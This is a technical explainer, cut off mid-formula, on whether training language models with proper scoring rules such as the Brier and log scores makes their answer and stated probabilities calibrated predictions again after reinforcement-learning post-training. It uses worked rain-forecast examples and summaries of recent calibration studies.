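# Training language models with proper scoring rules: does it make their probabilities predictions again?

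## What does it mean for a language model's probability to be a prediction?

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. In pretraining, developers train it on a very large body of existing text. The resulting "base model" gives probabilities that are predictions, because they estimate how often each token follows the given text. In post-training, developers train the model further, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes whole answers and an algorithm makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. The probabilities then describe what the model tends to write, and they need not match how likely anything else is.

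Training with proper scoring rules is one proposed way to make a language model's probabilities predictions again. The model writes a probability, such as "0.7", next to an answer or a forecast, and receives a reward from a formula whose expected value is highest when that number equals the true chance. Forecasters have long used such formulas, but *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that they had seen little use in the reinforcement learning of language models. Judging this proposal requires knowing what reinforcement learning does to a prediction, which a single event with a 70% chance can show.

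### From prediction to policy

Suppose a model reads the question "Will it rain tomorrow?" and can continue with "yes" or "no". In the text from which it learns, "yes" follows 70% of the time. Let p be the probability that the model gives to "yes". Pretraining minimises the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came. Its average here is

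L(p) = −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p).

The slope of this curve, −0.7/p + 0.3/(1 − p), is zero only at p = 0.7, where the loss is 0.61. The loss is 0.69 at p = 0.5, 0.76 at p = 0.9 and 1.39 at p = 0.99. The loss at p = 0.99 is so high because a model that is nearly sure of "yes" incurs a large loss in the three cases out of ten when the answer is "no". Minimising the loss therefore moves p towards the frequency of "yes", even though the model is never given that frequency.

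Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, generalized this argument to cover whole answers as well as single tokens. If a model puts 70% on its top answer to each of a set of questions but is right on only 60% of them, moving some probability away from the top answer whenever it has 70% would lower the model's loss. They proved that a model's confidence in its top answer matches its accuracy if and only if no correction of this type would lower its loss. They assume that pretraining leaves no such easy gains, and support this assumption with partial proofs and considerable experimental evidence.

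A base model predicts text, though, so its 0.7 is a forecast of rain only to the extent that people's writing tracks the weather. *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (2025) separates distribution estimation, where the output should match the frequencies of the language, from response prediction, where the output should be the correct answer to a query. The worked example avoids this difference by assuming that "yes" follows as often as it rains.

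Reinforcement learning puts the same numbers to another use. It treats the model as a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output and that training adjusts to earn reward. In the description that Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, give, choosing a token is an action, and the prompt together with the tokens so far is the situation in which the policy acts. The most common reward in training models to reason is the correctness reward: 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one. If it rains with a chance of 70% and the model says "yes" with probability p, the expected reward is

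0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p.

For an event with a 70% chance, the average reward rises in a straight line with p, the probability that the model says "yes", so there is no optimum in the middle. A model that says "yes" 70% of the time is right 58% of the time, while a model that always says "yes" is right 70% of the time. The usual algorithms make outputs with above-average reward more likely. At p = 0.7, the average reward is 0.58 overall, 0.70 for "yes" and 0.30 for "no", so p increases. The overall average then rises, but it stays below the average for "yes" until p reaches 1. For an event with a 51% chance, p also reaches 1, only more slowly. The final probability therefore shows which answer is more likely, but not by how much.

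This is the best policy if only correctness counts, and a person taking a multiple-choice exam would do the same. The resulting probability of 1 is a problem only when somebody reads it as a forecast.

Korbak and Perez (2022) observed in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that plain reward maximisation always ends in this kind of collapse. A widely used method keeps the model near its starting point with a KL penalty. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one. It is the average, over the new model's outputs, of ln(new probability / old probability), and it is zero if nothing has changed. Training then maximises the expected reward minus β times this divergence, where β is the strength of the penalty and is chosen by the developer. *SuperHF* (2023) gives the solution in closed form. The best policy multiplies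 each output's old probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

In the rain example, the old probabilities and the expected rewards are both 0.7 for "yes" and 0.3 for "no". With β = 0.1, the weights are 0.7·e⁷ for "yes" and 0.3·e³ for "no". The old odds of 7 to 3 grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, and the answer probability of "yes" becomes 0.992. With a much stronger penalty, β = 1, it would be 0.78. No finite β leaves it at 0.7. The answer probability now depends on both the chance of rain and β, which an engineer chose for other reasons.

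Korbak and Perez read the penalised optimum as a Bayesian update, with the base model as the prior and the reward as evidence. The evidence is about which output is best, so the posterior is a distribution over good outputs, not a prediction. In the example, the prior already had the right chance of rain, and the update moved the probability away from that value. Damani and colleagues, following other work on reasoning models, trained without the penalty, and in that case the limit is again 1.

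*Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) reports that language models also struggle to predict the next token in ordinary text after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward is a proxy for people's preferences. It suggests that these models concentrate probability on particular stretches of text, which helps them plan a long answer but makes them worse at modelling documents they would not have written.

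### Measuring whether a probability is right

A model has more than one number that could count as its confidence. The answer probability is how likely the model is to produce a given answer. For a one-token answer such as "yes" or "B", this is the probability of that token. For free text, "Paris" and "It's Paris" should count as the same answer, so Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 responses to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. If 35 of the 50 agree, the answer probability is 0.7. The stated probability is the number the model writes in its output. The two can differ widely. A model could answer "yes" in 99 samples out of 100 and add "I am 70% confident" every time, which gives an answer probability of 0.99 and a stated probability of 0.7.

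A model is calibrated if the probabilities it attaches to claims match how often those claims are true. If it attaches 70% to a hundred claims and about seventy of them are true, it is calibrated at 70%. This has to be measured over a set of answers about which the model is equally unsure. A single answer about the capital of Australia cannot be right 70% of the time, because the capital does not change from day to day.

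The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers compute it by sorting forecasts into bins by probability, taking the gap in each bin between the average probability and the observed frequency, and averaging the gaps, weighted by bin size. If a model gives 0.9 to 100 claims, of which 70 are true, and 0.6 to another 100, of which 60 are true, the gaps are 0.2 and 0, and the ECE is 0.1. The policy that gives 0.992 to an event with a 70% chance has an ECE of 0.29. Some researchers use bins of equal width, others use bins with equal numbers of forecasts, and Nakkiran and colleagues use a smoothed variant, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little.

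Calibration alone is a weak requirement. In a town where it rains on 70% of days, a forecaster can have an ECE of zero by saying "70%" every morning. This forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that do not. The common measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly drawn event that happened received a higher probability than a randomly drawn event that did not, with ties counting half. If the events that happened received 0.8 and 0.6, and those that did not received 0.7 and 0.2, three of the four pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.75.

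Now suppose that out of 100 days in this town, 50 have low air pressure and 50 have high pressure. It rains on 45 of the low-pressure days and 25 of the high-pressure days.

| Forecaster | Low-pressure days | High-pressure days | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always states the base rate | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Uses the barometer, calibrated | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.74 |
| Uses the barometer, exaggerates | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.74 |

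The exaggerating forecaster has the same AUROC as the calibrated one, because AUROC depends only on how the days are ranked. But anyone who planned picnics by the exaggerated forecasts would stay home too often. Some scores, such as the Brier score, depend on both calibration and discrimination. The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. It is 0.21 for the base-rate forecaster and 0.17 for the calibrated forecaster who uses the barometer. A useful prediction needs both calibration and discrimination, so a result that reports only one is little evidence that the predictions are useful.

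### What post-training does to calibration

The early evidence came from multiple-choice exams, where the answer is a single letter and the model's probabilities for A, B, C and D are easy to read. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic base models with up to 52 billion parameters. They found the largest ones well calibrated on a wide range of such questions, and calibration mostly improved with size. The model had to see the lettered options before choosing, and replacing one option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) then plotted calibration on part of MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, for GPT-4 before and after post-training. The pretrained model was close to perfectly calibrated, and the post-trained model was clearly miscalibrated.

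In a side experiment, Kadavath and colleagues also looked at models after RLHF. These appeared badly miscalibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed them on three separate evaluations. The temperature is a constant that divides the model's log-probabilities, so raising it flattens the distribution. The arithmetic of the KL penalty suggests why such a simple adjustment could work. With β = 0.1 and a correctness reward, base probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 end at 0.917, 0.992 and 0.99996. Their order is unchanged and their scale is distorted in a fairly regular way, so a temperature of 5.7 brings them back to 0.60, 0.70 and 0.86. This is only an analogy, because RLHF rewards preference and not correctness. If training continues until a probability reaches 1, no temperature can recover the original value, and Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement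 learning might do damage that adjusting the temperature can't repair.

Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple made the most thorough recent measurement, running more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models with about half a billion to 70 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. When answering directly, in a word or a sentence, nearly all the base models were well calibrated, whatever their size. Many post-trained models were not, and these were typically overconfident. For one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, calibration error was fairly low in the base version and in a version after supervised fine-tuning, which imitates example answers under the same log loss as pretraining. The version that had also gone through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, was significantly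 miscalibrated. We would expect this pattern if the change of objective harms calibration.

In the same experiments, base models lost their calibration on mathematics and became underconfident when they reasoned step by step before answering, even without reinforcement learning. The most common answer among the samples was almost always right, but only a modest share of the samples gave it. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that this happens because a model cannot predict its own answer before working through the problem, so pretraining had no simple correction to learn. Reward is therefore not the only thing that can make an answer's probability differ from how often it is correct, and comparing a model that reasons at length with a calibrated base model is less straightforward than in the exam results.

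*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed one 8-billion-parameter Llama model through successive stages of post-training on 22,267 factual questions and counted wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. There were 63 for the base model, 258 after supervised fine-tuning, 621 after DPO and 852 after reinforcement learning with a correctness reward. The exact figures should be treated with some caution because the paper's tables are inconsistent, giving 38, 63 and 23 such errors for what should be the same base model. The direction of change is the same in all of them. The fourfold rise after supervised fine-tuning is hard to reconcile with the Mistral comparison, where that stage did little harm. One possible reason is that log loss secures calibration only on material like the training data, and people do not fine-tune chat models mainly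 on obscure trivia.

The loss of calibration seems to be reversible. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) applied several kinds of further training to Qwen3 models whose training had ended with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning brought the average expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.034, with an AUROC of 0.88. More reinforcement learning left the ECE at 0.135, and DPO gave similar results. As of September 2026, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still describes loss of calibration as the normal result of post-training, even where accuracy improves, and partly blames benchmarks that score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer.

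Nearly all of this concerns answer probabilities, and stated probabilities have a different history. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites work in which the confidence that instruction-tuned models stated in words was better calibrated than their token probabilities, which is one reason to ask for a number and train that. But base models were not good at stating probabilities either. When Damani and colleagues tested models on subjects outside the training data, the ECE of stated confidence was 0.40 for the base model and 0.46 after training on correctness alone. Applying a scoring rule to the stated number would therefore teach the model a kind of prediction that it had not learned to make well in pretraining, and might leave the answer probability unchanged.

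Training with a proper scoring rule makes a model's probabilities predictions again only if the stated numbers match frequencies and distinguish likely events from unlikely ones, including on questions unlike those in training. The reward must also be highest for an accurate report. Even then, the numbers may not be credences. A credence is a degree of belief, a state that represents how likely something is and guides inference and action accordingly. A model could learn to write "0.7" for the chance of rain on the right occasions, yet fail to take that chance into account when asked a moment later whether to pack an umbrella.

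## How does a proper scoring rule reward work?

### One training step

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) describes a training step for questions about the news. One question is whether the Trump administration would announce before March 1, 2026, that it was ending or suspending its 50% tariffs on imports from India. The model has access to news articles up to January 15, 2026. It reasons in writing, then gives a probability. A separate system, which does not see the forecast or the reasoning, determines the outcome from later articles. A scoring rule then converts the probability and the outcome into a reward.

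A single reward is a poor guide to the quality of a forecast, because almost any forecast scores badly when something surprising happens. Turtel and colleagues therefore have the model answer each question eight times. Sampling is random, so the responses can give different probabilities. The training algorithm, a variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from that response's reward. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. This applies to the whole response, including the reasoning, although nobody grades the reasoning. A response without a readable probability receives a fixed penalty, at least as bad as the score of the worst valid forecast.

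Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and four responses give it probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2. The reward is minus the Brier score, so the 0.9 response gets −0.01 if the event happens and −0.81 if it does not.

| Stated probability | Advantage if the event happens | Advantage if it does not | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.215 | −0.385 | +0.035 |
| 0.7 | +0.135 | −0.065 | +0.075 |
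| 0.6 | +0.065 | +0.065 | +0.065 |
| 0.2 | −0.415 | +0.385 | −0.175 |

If the event happens, the update most favours the response that states 0.9, and if it does not, the one that states 0.2. The response that states the true chance, 0.7, does best only in the last column, which weights the two outcomes by their chances.

### Why the true chance is the best report

Let c be the true chance of an event and q the stated probability. A scoring rule is proper if no report has a higher expected reward than q = c. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected reward. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005; journal version 2007) gives this definition.

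Some natural rewards fail this test. One is the probability that the model gave to what happened, which is q if the event happens and 1 − q if it does not. For a 70% event, the expected reward is the same straight line that the correctness reward produced, so the best report is again 1. Gneiting and Raftery call this the linear score and warn that it is improper despite its intuitive appeal. Another reward gives 1 if the outcome that the model called more likely happens and 0 otherwise. It is proper but not strictly proper. For the same 70% event, every report above 0.5 earns 0.7 on average, so training would not favor 0.7 over 0.99.

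With the Brier score as a (negative) reward, the proof of propriety takes two lines:

expected reward = −c(1 − q)² − (1 − c)q²
= −c(1 − c) − (q − c)².

The first term does not contain q, so the report cannot change it. The second term is zero when q = c and negative otherwise, so the rule is strictly proper. A wrong report lowers the average reward by exactly the square of its distance from the true chance. For a 70% event, stating 0.7 earns −0.21 on average, stating 0.5 earns −0.25, and stating 1 earns −0.30.

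The log score gives the logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened, so the expected reward is c ln q + (1 − c) ln(1 − q). Its slope, c/q − (1 − c)/(1 − q), is positive when q is below c and negative when q is above it, which again makes q = c the only maximum. This is the log loss of pretraining with its sign reversed. The loss from a wrong report is

c ln(c/q) + (1 − c) ln((1 − c)/(1 − q)),

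which is the KL divergence between the true distribution and the report, the same measure as in the KL penalty.

Unlike the Brier score, the log score penalizes an error of a given size more when the event's probability is near 0 or 1. Under the Brier score, an error of 0.05 lowers the expected reward by 0.0025 at any probability. Under the log score, stating 0.55 for a 50% event lowers the expected reward by 0.005, while stating 0.01 for a 6% event lowers it by 0.059, almost twelve times as much. Stating 1 for an event that doesn't happen gives a log reward of negative infinity, so Turtel and colleagues limit stated probabilities to the range from 0.001 to 0.999, which keeps the worst log reward of a valid forecast at about −6.9.

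The spherical score is a repaired version of the linear score. It divides the probability given to what happened by √(q² + (1 − q)²), which is the length of the arrow from the origin to the point (q, 1 − q). After this division every report is an arrow of length 1, and the expected reward depends only on the angle between the report and the true pair (c, 1 − c). It is highest when the two point in the same direction. The expected rewards for a 70% event under all four rules are:

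| Stated probability | Linear (improper) | Brier | Log | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.25 | −0.69 | 0.707 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | −0.21 | −0.61 | 0.762 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | −0.25 | −0.76 | 0.729 |
| 0.99 | 0.70 | −0.29 | −1.39 | 0.703 |
| 1 | 0.70 | −0.30 | −∞ | 0.700 |

### The general form

All well-behaved proper rules for yes-or-no events can be built the same way, starting from a convex curve G, which bends upwards like a bowl. The statistician Leonard Savage described this construction in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery gave a rigorous version. G(c) is the expected reward of a forecaster who states the true chance c. For the Brier score, G(c) = −c(1 − c), which is 0 when c is 0 or 1 and −0.25 when c is 0.5.

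Stating q amounts to choosing the straight line that touches the curve at q. If the event happens, the reward is the height of that line at 1, and if it does not, the height at 0:

reward if it happens = G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q)
reward if it does not = G(q) − qG′(q).

Here G′ is the slope of the curve. The expected reward is the height of the same line at c. The curve is bowl-shaped, so it lies above all the lines that touch it. No line is higher at c than the one that touches the curve there, so q = c is the best choice. With the Brier curve, stating 0.5 selects a flat line at −0.25. Stating 1 selects the line that rises from −1 to 0, which has a height of −0.30 at 0.7. The gap between line and curve is the loss from misreporting. If the curve has no straight stretches, each line touches it only once and the rule is strictly proper. The log score's curve becomes vertical at both ends, which produces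 its infinite penalties.

Another description, which Gneiting and Raftery take from work by Mark Schervish in 1989, connects scoring rules to decisions. For example, the residents of a town might all read the same rain forecast, and each carry an umbrella if the forecast exceeds a personal threshold t. Each person's loss is t for carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 1 − t for getting wet without one, so t is the threshold that minimizes their expected loss. After a forecast of q, the people who incur a loss are those with thresholds above q if it rains, and those with thresholds below q if it doesn't. The negative of the town's total loss is a proper score. If thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it equals half the negative Brier score.

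Changing the spread of thresholds gives other scoring rules. In the beta family, the share of people at threshold t is proportional to t^(α−1)(1 − t)^(β−1), where the designer chooses α and β. Turtel and colleagues tried Beta(2,8), which puts most of the weight on low probabilities, and Beta(8,8), which concentrates it near 0.5. Under Beta(8,8), stating 0.99 for a 90% event barely lowers the expected reward, because hardly anyone has a threshold between the two numbers. The log score corresponds to a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)), which grows without limit as t approaches 0 or 1. The same report is best under all these rules, but the models Turtel and colleagues trained with them behaved somewhat differently.

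### Rewarding information as well as calibration

Stating the base rate every time would maximise a reward for calibration alone, but not the Brier reward. Allan Murphy showed why in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), where he split the average score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

To compute them, one groups the forecasts by stated probability and finds how often the event happened in each group. Reliability is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the group's frequency. Despite its name it is a penalty, and a calibrated forecaster has a reliability of zero. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall base rate, so it is large when the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, and no forecaster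 can change it. The three forecasters from the town with 70% rainy days score as follows:

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always states the base rate | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Uses the barometer, calibrated | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Uses the barometer, exaggerates | 0.065 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.235 |

The exaggerating forecaster knows more than the one who repeats the base rate but has a worse score, because exaggerating worsens the score more than using the barometer improves it. With training on the Brier score, this forecaster could improve in two ways, by making the probabilities less extreme or by finding better evidence.

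Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a short derivation of the split, which replaces every forecast with the frequency observed for its group. The resulting drop in the Brier score is the reliability term, and the amount by which the corrected forecasts score better than always forecasting the base rate is the resolution term. The same subtraction works for other scores. In *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008), Jochen Bröcker proved that every proper score splits in this way and that a better-informed forecaster has higher resolution.

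The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out that statistical correction can always repair reliability afterwards but cannot improve resolution. A developer who only wanted calibrated numbers could collect a model's forecasts, compare them with outcomes and adjust the probabilities to match, without any reinforcement learning. The stronger reason to use the score as a reward is that it also favours reasoning that distinguishes likely events from unlikely ones.

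### One outcome per question

The proofs above use the true chance c, which nobody observes. The tariff question has only one outcome, yes or no, so we can't measure how often the answer would have been yes. Training still works in expectation because it averages the score over many questions. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) gives the exact result. Suppose each case consists of some information and one outcome, and the forecaster chooses a probability for every possible state of the information. Under a strictly proper rule, the average score is best only if each of these probabilities equals the chance of the event given that information.

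The "true chance" therefore depends on what the forecaster can see. In the rainy town, a forecaster without a barometer should state 0.7 every day, while one with a barometer should state 0.9 on some days and 0.5 on others.

The same reasoning applies to questions whose answers already exist. Damani and colleagues note that a written answer is already right or wrong, but a predictor with limited information or computing power can still be uncertain which it is. If seven out of ten answers that look equally convincing to the model are right, reporting 0.7 gives the highest average reward.

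Rewards based on single outcomes are noisy. For a 70% event, stating 0.7 beats stating 0.9 by an average of 0.04 under the Brier reward, but on any one question it either loses by 0.08 or wins by 0.32. It takes about 84 independent questions like this for the average difference to reach twice its standard error, and about 1,340 to tell 0.7 from 0.75 with the same confidence. Halving the error to be detected quadruples the number of questions needed. Sampling more responses to the same question doesn't reduce this noise, because they are all scored against the same outcome. If the event happened, the highest forecast in the group always gets the largest advantage, even if the evidence didn't justify it.

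A model does not need 1,340 copies of one question, since what it learns from questions about tariffs may carry over to questions about elections. How far it carries over is an empirical question that the theorem does not settle. The theorem also concerns the average over all possible cases, not over a finite training set. Turtel and colleagues had 7,076 training questions with one outcome each, and a model that had memorised every outcome would earn the maximum reward by stating probabilities of 0 or 1. They therefore measured performance on 965 other questions kept out of training.

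### From weather forecasts to language models

The Brier score began as a way to stop weather forecasters from gaming their evaluations. Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, where people had argued for decades over how to grade forecasts. In Brier (1950), *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, he complained that a forecaster might find it easier to study the grading system than the weather, and end up "hedging" or "playing the system". He wanted a score that would not influence the forecaster in any undesirable way. He added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his score runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern one. Ten sample forecasts scored 0.19, better than the 0.42 for stating the observed rain frequency of 30% every time. In a longer series of 85 forecasts, it rained only about half the time when forecasters had stated 80% or more. Brier thought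 some of the early criticism of his method came from disappointment at how seldom anyone could predict rain with confidence.

The statistician I. J. Good proposed the log score in 1952. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, John McCarthy gave the first clear statement of propriety in its present form in 1956. The spherical score came from psychology in the 1960s. The word "proper" apparently dates from a 1968 paper by Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy. Economists later used such rules to elicit people's existing beliefs, and forecasting tournaments use them to rank participants. Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the log score.

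In one sense, proper scoring rules have trained language models from the start, because the log loss used in pretraining is the log score applied to the next token. The newer idea is to score a probability that the model writes as text. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) explains why reinforcement learning helps with this. Training a model on examples of correct confidence statements requires knowing its real chance of being right on each question, which can't be observed. Earlier projects estimated that chance, for instance from how often repeated answers agreed, so the trained model could be no better than the estimates. With a scoring rule, developers can compute the reward from the stated probability and whether the answer was right.

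Bani-Harouni and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answer trivia questions and state its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. They rewarded the stated confidence with the log score and treated the answer as fixed, so training changed only the confidence. They say they were the first to optimise this score in a language model through reinforcement learning. In the same year, Damani and colleagues added the Brier score to a correctness reward, which trained the answer and the confidence together. Turtel and colleagues then applied the method to events that had not yet happened at the date of the evidence, which is much closer to the task Brier designed his score for.

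## Which of the model's probabilities does the reward make predictive?

A model that answers "yes" and adds "0.7" has an answer probability, a stated probability of 0.7, and a third probability, that of writing "0.7" rather than another number. The third exists because the model writes numbers token by token, like any other text, and it might be 0.95. Which of the three becomes a prediction depends on what the developer feeds into the scoring rule.

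### Scoring the stated number

In the methods of Bani-Harouni, Damani, Turtel and their colleagues, the scoring rule sees only the number in the text. Let π(q) be the probability that the model writes the number q. For an event with chance c, the expected Brier loss is

expected loss = Σ π(q) · [c(1 − c) + (q − c)²].

The expected loss is a weighted average of the losses of the individual reports, so it is lowest when all the weight is on the best report. If the chance of rain is 70%, the best policy writes "0.7" every time. The token probabilities of the number therefore concentrate on one output, just as those of the answer did under the correctness reward. The number written is a prediction because it matches the chance of rain. The probability of writing it, now close to 1, is still a policy and carries no information about the weather.

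If the model writes 0.6 half the time and 0.8 half the time, its expected loss is 0.22, against 0.21 for a steady 0.7. It doesn't help that the reports are right on average, because

expected loss = c(1 − c) + (average report − c)² + variance of the reports.

Variance in a model's reports can raise its expected loss more than a sizeable error does. Bereket and Leskovec simulated a 70% event with policies that spread their probability over the reports 0.01, 0.02, ..., 0.99. One of these policies peaks at 0.7 but has a standard deviation of about 0.15. By the formula above, its expected Brier loss is about 0.235, slightly worse than that of a model that always states 0.55.

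Such a spread across samples is noise, not the model's doubt about the chance of rain, and the reward penalises it. A single probability already includes any doubt about the chance. A forecaster who finds 0.6 and 0.8 equally plausible should state 0.7, which is the overall chance of rain.

A developer can remove some of this noise by averaging. Whatever the outcome, the squared error of the average report is lower than the average squared error of the reports by exactly their variance. Damani and colleagues held an answer fixed, sampled the analysis of its uncertainty several times and averaged the stated numbers. The Brier score improved only modestly, because their trained model usually stated nearly the same number each time. Some of the remaining spread may be unavoidable when a model writes a single response, because one chain of reasoning can turn up a consideration that another misses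 and the model has no other responses to average.

### Scoring the whole distribution over numbers

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, avoid sampling the numbers at all. The model answers a question, and the text continues with "Confidence:". At that point the model has a probability πᵢ for each whole number i from 0 to 100, and the "tokenized Brier score" uses all of them:

loss = Σ πᵢ (y − i/100)²,

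where y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. This equals the average loss from drawing one number at random and scoring it. Computing it directly removes the noise from drawing numbers, though not the noise from having one outcome per question. The loss is also a smooth function of the model's parameters, so ordinary gradient descent can minimise it without reinforcement learning.

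Training all 101 probabilities does not produce a meaningful distribution, such as a range of plausible chances, because the loss is linear in the probabilities πᵢ. Li and colleagues prove that the expected loss is therefore lowest when the number nearest to the true chance has all the probability. For an answer with a 66.7% chance of being right, the optimum is to write "67" with probability 1. They also used a scale from 0 to 9, on which the digit i stands for i/9, so the best report for a 70% chance is "6", meaning 0.667.

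A loss on the average number, (Σ πᵢ · i/100 − y)², would neither penalise the spread nor make it informative. Putting half the probability on 60 and half on 80 would score the same as putting all of it on 70.

Li and colleagues trained three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from Wikipedia. On new HotpotQA questions, the ECE fell from 0.48 to 0.04 for Llama and from 0.68 to 0.10 for Ministral, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for Qwen. Averaged over five datasets, Llama's ECE fell from 0.28 to 0.11, while its AUROC rose only from 0.59 to 0.67. So much of the gain came from lowering confidence that had been too high overall, and less came from better distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

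### Scoring the answer probability

A "typed decision model" receives a text, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option without generating any text. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model for routing legal documents and explains how reinforcement learning could train these probabilities directly.

Let pₐ be the probability of option a, and let cₐ be 1 if that option is correct and 0 otherwise. The model draws an option at random according to its probabilities and receives the reward cₐ − pₐ. A correct option that had a probability of 0.9 earns 0.1, and a wrong one with the same probability earns −0.9. The basic policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, then changes the parameters in the direction of the reward times ∇ log pₐ, where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters. Averaged over the draws, this direction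 is

Σ pₐ (cₐ − pₐ) ∇ log pₐ = Σ (cₐ − pₐ) ∇pₐ = −½ ∇ Σ (pₐ − cₐ)².

The first step uses p ∇ log p = ∇p, and the second holds because the gradient of (pₐ − cₐ)² is 2(pₐ − cₐ)∇pₐ. The last sum is the Brier loss over all the options, so the average update is half the gradient step that lowers the Brier loss. Antunes and colleagues credit this observation to Anthony Maio, who developed eve-rlcd, a small open decision model.

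In the rain example, let p again be the probability of "yes". The correctness reward pushed p upwards with a constant strength of 0.4. Subtracting the answer's probability adds a push of 1 − 2p, which makes the total

0.4 + 1 − 2p = 2(0.7 − p).

Training pushes the probability of the token "yes" up when it is below 0.7 and down when it is above. The push is zero at 0.7, the chance of rain, so the probability settles there, and in this case a token probability becomes a prediction.

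This result depends on REINFORCE treating the reward as a fixed number, even though the reward contains pₐ. For a 70% event, the average reward is highest at p = 0.6, so cₐ − pₐ is not a proper scoring rule. A method that searched for the policy with the highest average reward would end at the wrong probability. *this-that-model-1.0* (2026) uses a reward without this problem for another typed decision model. The reward is 2p_Y − Σ pₐ², where Y is the option that turns out to be right. This equals 1 minus the Brier loss, so it is highest, on average, at the true chances.

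Reinforcement learning is necessary here only when the developer finds out just whether the chosen option was right. For example, an office that sends a letter to one department may learn that it was the wrong one without learning which was right. When the developer knows the correct option, applying the Brier or log loss directly to the probabilities leads to the same optimum without the random draws. Antunes and colleagues train their model this way.

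A model with calibrated answer probabilities chooses poorly if it samples its answer from them. In the rain example, saying "yes" 70% of the time is right less often than always saying "yes". Typed decision models avoid this conflict by returning the probabilities and letting other software choose.

Their probabilities also sum to 1 by construction, whereas stated numbers may not. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question. At most one distinct answer could be right, so the confidence in the distinct answers should have summed to no more than 1. After training with the Brier score, the sums were close to 1 on questions like those in training but tended to exceed 1 on other datasets.

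### Why an answer looks certain after reasoning

Scoring the probability of the answer is simplest when the model answers immediately. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the probability of the final answer token is conditional on that reasoning, so it measures something different.

In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) tested three Qwen3 models before doing any fine-tuning of their own. They drew 64 responses per question from each model, on questions about common sense and content moderation. Depending on the model and the dataset, the models gave their final answer a probability above 0.99 in 94.6% to 99.9% of responses, yet got 18% to 33% of the questions wrong.

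By the time the model writes its answer, its reasoning has usually reached a conclusion, and the answer token only repeats it. Yaldiz and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different answer. The models switched to the new conclusion in 92% to 100% of cases, again with near certainty. The probability of the final token therefore measures how clearly the reasoning points to an answer rather than how likely that answer is to be right.

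*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar effect in models that answer questions about images. After one round of reasoning and answering, the probability of the answer in the next round was close to 1. The more often an answer appeared in the reasoning, the higher its probability tended to be, even when the answer was wrong.

The uncertainty has moved from the answer token to the choice of reasoning. If r is a chain of reasoning, the probability of "yes" before the model starts to reason is

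P(yes | question) = Σ P(r | question) · P(yes | question, r),

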